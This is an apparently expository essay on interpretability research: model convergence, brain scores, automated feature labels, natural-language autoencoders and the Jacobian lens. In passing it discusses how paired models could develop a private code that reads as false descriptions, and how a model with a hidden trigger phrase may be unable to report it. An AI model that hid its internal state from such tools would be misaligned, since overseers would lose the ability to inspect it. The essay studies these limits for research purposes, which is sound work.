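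They interpret this as convergence on how to read the input but not on how to reason about it. The early score is hard to interpret because they did not calibrate their scores as Gröger and colleagues did, and 800 problems are few compared with the thousands of numbers in an activation. Chance would raise the scores, so it is less likely to explain the lower late score. Some of the drop may still occur because models with different vocabularies prepare their output differently.

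Similarity was also higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). We would expect the opposite if models became similar by getting closer to the truth. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest this is because there are few correct ways to do a calculation but many ways to reason about common sense, though they say this needs testing.

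The result hardest to reconcile with the Platonic hypothesis is that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. Their average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. The overlap between their five nearest neighbours was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Random pairing would give less than 0.01, so chance can't explain the similarity. The likely reason is that two questions with similar wording produce similar activations in any network of this type, whatever its weights, and training then makes the networks less alike as each develops its own ways of using the text.

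High similarity between two language models is therefore weak evidence of shared concepts unless it exceeds the similarity between untrained versions of those models. This is less of a problem when comparing a vision model with a language model, because a photograph and its caption share no surface details, so two untrained networks would probably show little similarity.

### Comparing models with brains

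*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies that compare language models with recordings of human brain activity. In most of them, volunteers read, listen or watch while a scanner tracks blood flow in their brains, and a model receives the same material. Researchers then look for weighted sums of the model's activations that predict the response at each place in the brain. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses is the model's brain score.

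The studies disagree about whether larger models are more like brains. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rise with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Two other studies also found that larger models did better, but larger models have longer lists of activations, which make it easier to fit almost anything. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child to hear, already scored almost as high as models trained on billions. Further improvement at predicting text did not make models more like brains.

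López-Cardona and colleagues think the evidence supports the hypothesis that larger and more capable models are more like brains, though they accept that size and skill at prediction do not fully explain the similarity. The evidence that models are somewhat similar to brains is stronger than the evidence that the similarity grows with size and capability. Merlin and Toneva, for example, controlled for information about individual words and for how well the models predicted text, and found that the models still predicted activity in the brain's language areas.

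Brain scores are also limited because they measure similarity in only one direction. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, and 50 of them track things that people's brains also track. The weighted sums can use those 50 and ignore the rest, so the model may score as well as one that has only the 50. A high brain score is evidence that a model has some of the distinctions people make, but not that it lacks distinctions people don't make. A model could gain alien concepts as it improved without its brain score falling.

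There is evidence that vision models are diverging from the primate brain. Networks such as AlexNet, which learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, much better than earlier hand-designed models. But Linsley and colleagues, in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), report that networks have become steadily worse at predicting this activity as they have become more accurate on ImageNet. They found this both on Brain-Score, the standard benchmark, and in recordings that show how responses vary across an image. They conclude that networks trained on ImageNet learn different features from those the cortex encodes. The title of a 2025 paper makes the more general claim that *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*.

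The finding fits the last stage of Olah's graph, in which stronger models become less like people. But the recordings came from monkeys, and the inferior temporal cortex is only one part of the visual system. People might have concepts for the newer features even if neurons in that region do not respond to them. The result also covers only networks trained to classify photographs, so it may not apply to language models, which learn from what people write.

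### Asking people what is similar

Researchers can also ask people directly which things are alike. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three things and picks the one that least belongs. For a model, researchers find the two things with the closest activations and count the third as its choice. Random choices would match a person's a third of the time.

Asked to pick the odd one out from "wolf", "truck" and "oak", most people would probably choose the truck, because the others are alive. Model B in the six-word example places the words at 11, 1 and 20, so the wolf and the oak are closest and the truck is the odd one out. Model A places them at 1, 11 and 20, so the truck and the oak are closest and the wolf is the odd one out. The two models have perfect neighbour overlap, but only Model B matches the likely human answer. Comparing models with human judgements can therefore reveal differences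 in broad structure that neighbour overlap misses.

These tests measure the similarities people notice without help, but people can learn to notice others. A botanist and a child would often judge plants differently, although the child could learn to see what the botanist sees. A mismatch between a model and ordinary judgements might therefore mean that the model has a concept people haven't named, or only that it has an expert's concept. A match does not show that people can interpret the model's features.

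### From agreement to understanding

Even strong convergence between models would support the claim that people can understand their concepts only if the models converged because the world has a limited number of good summaries, as Wentworth argues. But most of these models learned from things people made, so two models could agree because both have learned how people divide up the world. People decide what to photograph and what to write in the captions, and cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see. CLIP, one of the five families of vision models in Gröger and colleagues' study, learned from images paired with text.

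Some evidence points towards this explanation. Usama and Chang cite research showing that models become more similar when their training data and tasks overlap. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison, agree more about common words than about rare ones. Disagreement shrinks roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, so it is about half as large for a word that is four times as common. This could be because more data about any real thing leads learners to the same summary, or because the models have read many of the same sentences about that thing. Comparing models trained on data that people did not select, such as continuous readings from instruments, would help separate these explanations.

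If shared data is the cause, current language models should be easier for people to understand, because training on human text would lead them toward human concepts. There would be much less reason to expect human concepts in a model that learned from molecules, telescope readings or games against itself.

Comparing images with captions also can't reveal much about concepts that people lack words for. A caption contains only what someone put into words, so a language model can agree with a vision model only about things that people can describe, or that it can infer from descriptions. In large collections, vision models still share neighbours with each other much more than with language models, which suggests that they may share fine distinctions that captions leave out. But these could be as ordinary as the exact shade of a wall, and the result alone can't show whether any of them are concepts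 that people lack words for.

Models can agree on patterns that people don't notice, as Ilyas and colleagues showed with altered photographs. Agreement among models is evidence that a pattern is not a quirk of one network, but it doesn't show whether people can learn the pattern.

It is also hard to say what a shared representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If a state in someone's brain occurs when they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light, it isn't obvious why the state means "dog" and not "dog, or horse in poor light". Similarity scores cannot settle this, because two networks that both responded to dogs and to badly lit horses would agree under either interpretation. Grue raises the same problem. A model that grouped emeralds by greenness and one that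 grouped them by grueness would give the same neighbours to every photograph of an examined emerald taken before the chosen date.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses a representation, which is close to the test of changing a feature and observing what happens. Usama and Chang tried something similar with a probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly. On other models, the probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But removing the information it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. The models may share a little information about whether their answers are right, but they appear to make almost no use of it.

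A model that diverges from people isn't necessarily hard to understand, either. The network that added numbers on a clock face worked differently from people, but its method was easy to understand.

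## Labelling a feature with the nearest human word

A similarity score can show that two networks group the same things together, but not what the things in a group have in common. To find out, someone has to look at individual features and describe what each one responds to. Bricken and colleagues did this by hand for a few features, such as the one for Arabic script, but a dictionary with millions of features needs a faster method, so researchers ask language models to write the labels.

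### From examples to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of varied text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires. Mark the tokens that set it off and note how strongly it fired.
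3. Ask a language model what the marked tokens have in common. Its answer is the label.
4. Give the label to a language model, along with new excerpts, and ask it to predict where the feature fires.
5. Compare the predictions with the feature's real firings to get a score.

Writing labels for a million features was estimated to cost about $200. To score a label, researchers at first had the language model use it to predict how strongly the feature fires on every token, and took the correlation with the real strengths as the score. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests. In detection, the model only has to predict whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it is given an excerpt with some tokens marked and has to predict whether the marks are right. Fuzzing scores agreed best with people's ratings of the same labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

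The label is usually the nearest ordinary description, which may fit the feature poorly. Paulo and colleagues show a feature that fired on phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Most readers would guess that it tracks going back. The label begins "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", a description that also fits "she walked into the kitchen". Returning appears in the label only as a frequent case.

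The label a language model writes depends heavily on which excerpts it sees. If they all come from the strongest firings, the label tends to be specific and fits those examples well, but it misses many weaker firings. If they come from the whole range, the label covers more but can become too broad to be useful. One feature's label was "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which describes almost any noun.

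### A label that fits every top example

Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 of the 10 million tokens, and its label is "cooking". In the whole collection, 5,000 tokens have to do with cooking, and the feature fires on 3,000 of them. The label's precision is the share of cooking tokens on which the feature fires, which is 60%. Its recall is the share of the feature's firings that have to do with cooking, which is only 30%. The label can still look perfect if it fits the strongest firings best:

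| Strength of firing | Tokens | Tokens about cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Weakest | 6,000 | 500 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,000 |

Someone who read the top 40 examples, or even the top 1,000, would not find one that was about anything else. The label's score would then depend almost entirely on how they tested it:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 of the strongest firings and 100 random tokens on which the feature is silent | 100% correct |
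| 100 firings of all strengths and 100 random tokens on which the feature is silent | About 65% correct |
| All 10 million tokens | 99.91% correct |
| Tokens that are about cooking and set off the feature, as a share of those that do either | 25% |

The 99.91% is little evidence that the label fits, because a label that applied to no tokens would score about 99.90%. The test that gives 65% doesn't account for the 2,000 cooking tokens on which the feature is silent. They are so rare among silent tokens that a random sample of 100 would almost never include one, so a label without these errors would also score about 65%.

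Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked for this problem in 18 measures that researchers use or could use. They tested whether each measure's score fell when they made a correct label too narrow, by randomly deleting half of the cases it covers, or too general. Only five measures passed both tests, including the overlap in the last row of the table. Looking only at top examples failed, and so did the common practice of mixing top examples with random ones. They give the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats. "Animal" and "pet" both fit every picture that activates it, so the top examples can't show which label is better.

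Real labels have errors of about this size. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 highest-scoring labels. For each label, they generated sentences containing words that fit it and searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire. The labels averaged 64% precision and 50% recall. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

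The original scores came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five with its strongest firings and five chosen at random. Among the 300 labels, those with higher scores did not have better precision and recall. This is partly because Huang and colleagues sampled only labels that had scored at least 0.8, so the scores varied little. They also studied single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things and so have no good short label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for autoencoder features score much better than labels for neurons, but they can still have the same kinds of error.

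### Song titles, dates and coffins

Researchers knew that top examples could mislead before they automated labelling. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues fed BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, sentences from four collections and read the ten in each that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question website were all questions about the meaning of a song. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a bag. A researcher with only one of these collections would have been confident in a label that was probably wrong.

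Bolukbasi and colleagues asked two annotators to look for patterns in lists of sentences. Both found one in 80% of the lists of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for randomly chosen directions, but in only 14% of lists of random sentences. The researchers attribute this to the model giving similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also fills a different region of the activation space, so the furthest sentences in one collection may have nothing to do with those in another, even along the same direction. The study was small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but it is a good reason not to treat a coherent list of examples as evidence that the network uses the concept they share.

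The illusion can persist in newer models with automated labels. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested publicly available autoencoders for Meta's language model Llama 3.1. A feature labelled "references to coffee" fired on both "coffee shop" and "coffin", apparently because it tracked the letters "coff". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model stopped writing "coffin" and used words like "casket". Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, fired on other words containing "mor". A third, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on photographic exposure.

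These features were easy to understand once someone had tried the right texts. A string of letters is not an alien concept, and "the word 'exposure'" is a good label. The examples are hand-picked, so they do not show how often labels are wrong. They matter because each wrong label made a feature look like a familiar concept and gave no reason to look further. A feature that tracked something people had never thought of could get a label like "coffee" in the same way, and it would be much harder to think of the texts that expose the mistake.

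### Texts that should set off a feature but don't

The examples on which a feature fires can't show where it fails to fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature fires and asked it to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. The method doesn't use a label, so a bad label can't cause a low result.

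They sampled features from a dictionary of a million for Gemma 2, a small Google model, and could test 2,061 of them. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9. Most of these features were sensitive, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The language model may have written poor imitations, so people compared the texts that had failed to set off a feature with its real examples, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

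Such a feature has a plausible label but tracks something narrower. A feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra if the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra, much as the Arabic feature missed words that another feature covered. In other cases the feature may respond to a distinction that people reading the examples do not notice. Average sensitivity also falls as dictionaries get larger, so splitting activations into more features does not automatically bring the features closer to human concepts.

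### Labels for nearly random features

If top examples along a random direction usually have something in common, an automated labeller should be able to describe them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by limiting what parts of an autoencoder could learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. In a stricter version, they froze the encoder at random values, so training could change how strongly an input had to match a feature to activate it, but not what the feature responded to.

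A language model wrote labels for 200 features from each autoencoder, using up to 15 of the excerpts that most activated each feature. It then used each label to judge whether the feature fired in each of 100 excerpts. The feature fired in half of them, so guessing would be right half the time. The model's judgments were right 90% of the time for an ordinary autoencoder and 88% for the version with constrained directions. With the random encoder, they were still right more than 70% of the time for about 30% of the features. Some of the best-labelled features from the two restricted versions had understandable themes, such as expressions of future events and deadlines.

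The close match between 90% and 88% is less damaging than it looks. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, which leaves a great deal of room within 37 degrees of any direction, and the encoder in this version could learn freely, so its features were not random in any strong sense. The random encoder is a fairer test of labels for arbitrary features, and its features did much worse. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not the method. Their result still counts against relying on label scores alone. A label score measures only whether the texts that activate a feature share a theme that a language model can put into words, and such themes appear nearly everywhere in a network that places similar texts close together.

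### Labels that survive

Many labels do hold up when researchers test them in other ways. Ronge and colleagues found a different coffee feature, in an earlier layer of the same model, that behaved as its label suggested. It fired on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When they amplified it, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. Abstract labels could work too. A feature labelled as regret, mourning and sadness fired on words such as "grief" and "sorrow". When they amplified it and asked the model to continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was", the model wrote a melancholy story.

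Paulo and colleagues developed a systematic version of this test. They have the model write text with and without a feature amplified, and measure how much more a second language model expects the label after reading the amplified text. Labels for trained features scored higher than labels for an untrained autoencoder, and higher than real features paired with random labels. Some features that were hard to label from the texts that activate them were easy to label from their effects. One had no simple pattern in its inputs, but made the model write words related to reputation. A feature may therefore score poorly on the usual test only because researchers labelled it from its inputs and not its effects.

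Researchers need to test both when a feature fires and what happens when they change it, because the first doesn't, in general, determine the second. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a version of this. An intervention can push activations in a direction in which they never vary on ordinary text, and then observing ordinary text can't show how the rest of the network will respond. In one example, a model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked as most strongly associated with the task barely changed the chance of "Turkish". Switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 35% to 40%.

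They picked that example after seeing the results, but the overall pattern was similar. They switched off single features in four pairs of models and autoencoders and recorded whether the right answer became more or less likely. Predictions based on how the feature's activity correlated with the answer got the direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases. These predictions could also be "no change", which probably explains why their accuracy was below 50%. Predictions calculated from the network's weights were right in 91% to 97% of cases.

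When a label correctly predicts both when a feature fires and what happens when researchers alter the feature, there is good reason to think the model has something close to that human concept and uses it. Researchers have found enough such cases to rule out the view that labels are mostly illusions, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many of the millions of automated labels would pass both tests. Even if every published label were correct, that would be evidence only about the features researchers could label.

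### What the search leaves out

Many methods for looking inside models start from concepts people already have. Pierucci and colleagues point out that a probe needs examples that people have already sorted, and that one well-known method for image models compares each unit with a fixed list of objects, textures and colours. These methods can show that a model represents a human concept, but they cannot find a concept that nobody thought to look for. Autoencoders do not start from human concepts, so in principle they could find others, but in practice people and language models then judge each feature by how well they can describe it.

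Suppose a filter of this kind keeps 90% of the features that track familiar concepts and 5% of those that track unfamiliar ones. It would give these results for two very different dictionaries of 1,000 features:

| In the dictionary | Familiar features kept | Unfamiliar features kept | Familiar share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar, 100 unfamiliar | 810 | 5 | 99% |
| 300 familiar, 700 unfamiliar | 270 | 35 | 89% |

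The filter discarded 185 features from one model and 695 from the other. Looking only at the labelled features would give the impression that both models consisted almost entirely of human concepts. The number of discarded features is therefore much more informative than the quality of those that remain. An unfamiliar feature can also pass the filter and look familiar if it fires most strongly on something that has a name.

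Autoencoders miss part of a model's activations before anyone labels their features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common, although their reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder they trained on Gemma captured 85% of the variation, and the remaining 15% belongs to no feature, so it can't be labelled.

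Rare and complicated features then drop out at the next stage. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a model with a dictionary of about 131,000 features for each layer, 15% of the features never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. Their excerpts were 32 tokens long, so they expected to miss features that depend on longer passages. Tian and colleagues had to set aside 79% of the features they drew from the million-feature dictionary, mostly because the features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the excerpts were shortened, and they note that this may favour simpler features. These methods are badly suited to finding a concept that depends on many clues spread over several pages, as an oversized concept might.

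With image models, the concept also has to be put into words before it can be labelled. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted automated labelling to these models by having one model caption each part of a picture. A language model then works out the label from the captions alone, so it can't describe a visual pattern that no caption mentions. The researchers also found that the standard measures of how interpretable an autoencoder is did not correlate with the label scores or with one another, so choosing features by a different measure would give a different selection.

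Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for unfamiliar concepts among features that appear reliably across many texts and have specific, repeatable effects, but whose labels keep changing between attempts. This seems a sensible place to start, because it treats a failed label as a reason to study a feature rather than discard it. Most such features would probably turn out to be ordinary. A feature might have been poorly trained, depend on long passages, or track something as simple as the letters "coff", and researchers would have to rule out all of these explanations before calling its concept unfamiliar.

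## How much of a model's internal state can be put into words

An autoencoder splits an activation into features, and a label then describes one feature in a few words. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that start from the whole activation. One trains a model to describe an activation in a few paragraphs, and the other finds the words that the activation makes the original model more likely to say later. Both miss part of the activation, and researchers can measure how much.

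### From numbers to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together, both of which begin as copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer reads an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. The hope is that the reconstructor can succeed only if the description contains most of what was in the activation. Each round of training has four steps:

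1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. They insert the activation into a fixed prompt in place of a word, and the verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one they recorded, reads the description and produces an activation.
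4. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to close copies, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its copies closer.

A copy of the model with no further training writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They showed Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked for the four or five most important features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained.

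The score is the share of the variation in activations that the copies capture. If always guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstructor's squared error is 3, the score is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the head start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

The missing 20 to 40% is a share of the variation in the model's internal state, not a share of its concepts. Suppose 70% of the variation comes from the topic and the last few words, 29% from grammar and position, and 1% from a concept that people have no word for. The verbalizer and reconstructor could score 0.99 and miss only the unnamed concept. The missing variation also includes anything the verbalizer left out for lack of space and any mistakes the reconstructor made.

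The descriptions contain information that the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, and the new second lines mostly ended in "mouse" or "house".

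### Good copies from false descriptions

Training rewards the two models for understanding each other, whether or not a person can understand the text they use. In some early runs without the head start, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To check for a private code in the final version, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the models relied little on exact wording or order.

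The translation test would miss a code that changes what words refer to. If the verbalizer always described a text about dogs as a cake recipe, a French translation would still be about cake, and the reconstructor could still produce the activation for dogs.

Researchers outside Anthropic tried something similar with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one pair of models in the usual way. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement in the starting descriptions false. They then had Claude judge how many of the verbalizer's claims were true of the text:

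| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the head start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Score after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the head start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two pairs ended up almost equally good at rebuilding activations, although one pair's descriptions were almost entirely false. Training also made the ordinary descriptions less accurate. One likely reason the pairs performed similarly is that a few true details provide most of the information needed to rebuild the activations. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and a pair trained only on the part of each description about the last word scored 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a way that the reconstructor learned to use.

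Training did remove statements unrelated to the activation. In another run, every starting description ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. That sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 training steps, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every activation.

The result may not carry over to larger models. For Opus 4.6, the score was lower, at 0.61, and about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 24% of claims about specific details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to those that recur over several tokens, and checking them with other methods.

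An accurate description can let the reconstructor rebuild an activation without explaining that activation to a person. The reconstructor starts with the same early layers as the model under study, so if a description quoted the text the model had read, those layers could compute much the same activation, including any concept in it that nobody understands. A person reading the description would learn only what the text said. The training texts were longer than 500 tokens, so the descriptions are too short to quote them in full, but they do sometimes quote whole sentences. The share of an activation that people can learn about from its description could therefore be much smaller than the score.

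Some information may also be in a form that the verbalizer can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger, a phrase that sets off some behaviour. The model may be unable to report the phrase, even though other tools can detect it.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the second method. For each token in a model's vocabulary, it calculates the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that token, either immediately or later. This method doesn't depend on a model's ability to write a good description.

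Suppose researchers change the activation slightly at layer ℓ, while the model is reading token t, and measure how the activation at the last layer changes for that token and each later one, t′. For small changes the effect is roughly proportional, so a grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix can describe it. Each entry is the amount by which one number at the last layer changes for each unit of change in one number at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over all such pairs of tokens in a thousand texts:

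J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and over all t and t′ ≥ t

Here h stands for an activation. To read one, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply W_U, the matrix the model itself uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm step does the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest numbers are the lens's reading of the activation.

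Taking the average separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. Suppose two directions have these effects on the score for "bridge":

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Direction B | 6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The lens would associate direction A, but not direction B, with "bridge", although B has the largest effect in the first text. This suits Gurnee and colleagues, who are looking for representations that the model could put into words in many situations. But the lens could also miss a concept whose effect on the model's words depends heavily on context.

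The lens often finds words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of its variation. To measure this for individual concepts, researchers asked the model to tell them about a concept, recorded the activation, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Typically only 6 to 7% of the variation in what remained was in the J-space.

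### Taking the words away

The part of the model's internal state in the J-space is small, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced only the part of the representation in the J-space, and in 5% when they replaced only the much larger part outside it.

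They also tried suppressing the J-space across a range of layers. At each token, they removed the ten strongest word directions, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at judging whether a sentence was positive or grammatical, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. But under the strongest suppression, its score on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. It also became worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its school mathematics suffered much less when it could write out its steps, perhaps because it didn't have to keep them in the J-space.

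A model can use the same information both to answer questions about a text and to continue it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish.

### What the lens misses

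The lens can name a concept only if the name is a single token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, shows up as two separate words, and the reader has to realise that they belong together. A reading is also only a list, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. In the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or the lens fails to find it. They also could not make sense of some readings in later layers, which they say could be noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content that they failed to recognise.

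Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the paper. Among them were the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind its title. The theory holds that people are conscious of the information that the brain makes available to many of its specialised processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the work a landmark and see many parallels with the brain. But they note that models seem limited in what they can report about themselves, citing Anthropic's earlier study of how Claude does addition.

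In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues are more doubtful that the J-space plays the role the theory describes. They point out that a language model may have many circuits that the J-space doesn't directly affect. Neel Nanda's commentary includes a replication of some of the findings on an open model.

### What the rest might contain

The part of an activation outside the J-space might be routine processing with no concepts in it. Gurnee and colleagues found that most sparse autoencoder features lay outside the J-space, and that these were mostly low-level features that track syntax or do bookkeeping. In two-step questions, replacing the part of the intermediate concept outside the J-space changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the change from affecting the J-space in later layers.

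But routine processing can involve concepts. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them in roughly the right place, so it must be tracking their length. Yet no numbers appear in the J-space until someone asks how many characters a line has. Line length is a concept in the sense used here, and it is outside the J-space during this task even though people have a name for it. Much of what an expert knows is also hard to put into words, so a model's most unusual concepts could well be outside the J-space too.

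The evidence that reasoning passes through the J-space also comes from concepts with common names, such as spiders and countries. An intermediate step with no one-word name would be at least partly outside the J-space by definition, however important it was. Even with concepts as ordinary as numbers, replacing one number word with another often failed to change the answer, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that don't match the words. The description of the remaining features as mostly low-level may be biased towards familiar concepts, as other feature labels are.

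Most of the remainder is probably routine, because a model must track grammar, position and formatting at every token. The remainder's size is poor evidence that the model has concepts without words, because the J-space leaves out anything that takes two words to name. Stronger evidence would be a multi-step problem that a model could still solve with its J-space suppressed, using an intermediate step that nobody could name. The suppression experiments did not test for such problems.

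The activations of language models may also be unusually easy to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space is made of words because a language model can only produce words, and they predict that a model that also generates images could add a visual part to it. If they are right, the same calculation on a Go program would give directions for moves, which would show which moves an activation favoured but not why.

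## Measuring how well people understand a learned concept

Labels, word lists and written descriptions are supposed to help people understand what a model has learned, but researchers have mostly asked other models to judge whether they work. Researchers can also test people directly. A useful working criterion is that a person understands a concept to the extent that they can predict it on new cases. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, make this precise by treating a concept as a function that assigns a value to a model's input, its output or both, such as whether the model would refuse a request or whether its neuron 1383 fires. The person guesses the value for a new case, and the researcher compares the guess with the true value.

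The criterion doesn't require the concept to have a name, so the volunteer who learns to sort the smells of cellars and wet stones would pass. The criterion can also measure partial understanding.

### Prediction without explanation

Some people predict well but can't explain how. Kim and colleagues point out that native speakers produce fluent sentences but struggle to teach the rules behind them. Most English speakers would say "a lovely old wooden table" and reject "a wooden old lovely table". They would judge a phrase they had never heard just as reliably, yet few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. By the working criterion, they understand that rule very well. This seems right in one sense, because they group phrases in a way that supports prediction. But they would have trouble helping a learner or saying in advance where the rule breaks down.

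Well-chosen test cases can reveal part of what an explanation adds. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to coffee" that also activated on "coffin". Suppose two people study texts that activate it, and one decides that it tracks coffee while the other notices that it tracks the letters "coff". They would make the same predictions on a hundred texts about cafés and the weather, but different predictions on a text about a funeral that mentions a coffin. Someone with only a feel for a concept tends to do well on cases like the ones they learned from, so a demanding test should include unusual cases and ask what change to a case would change the answer.

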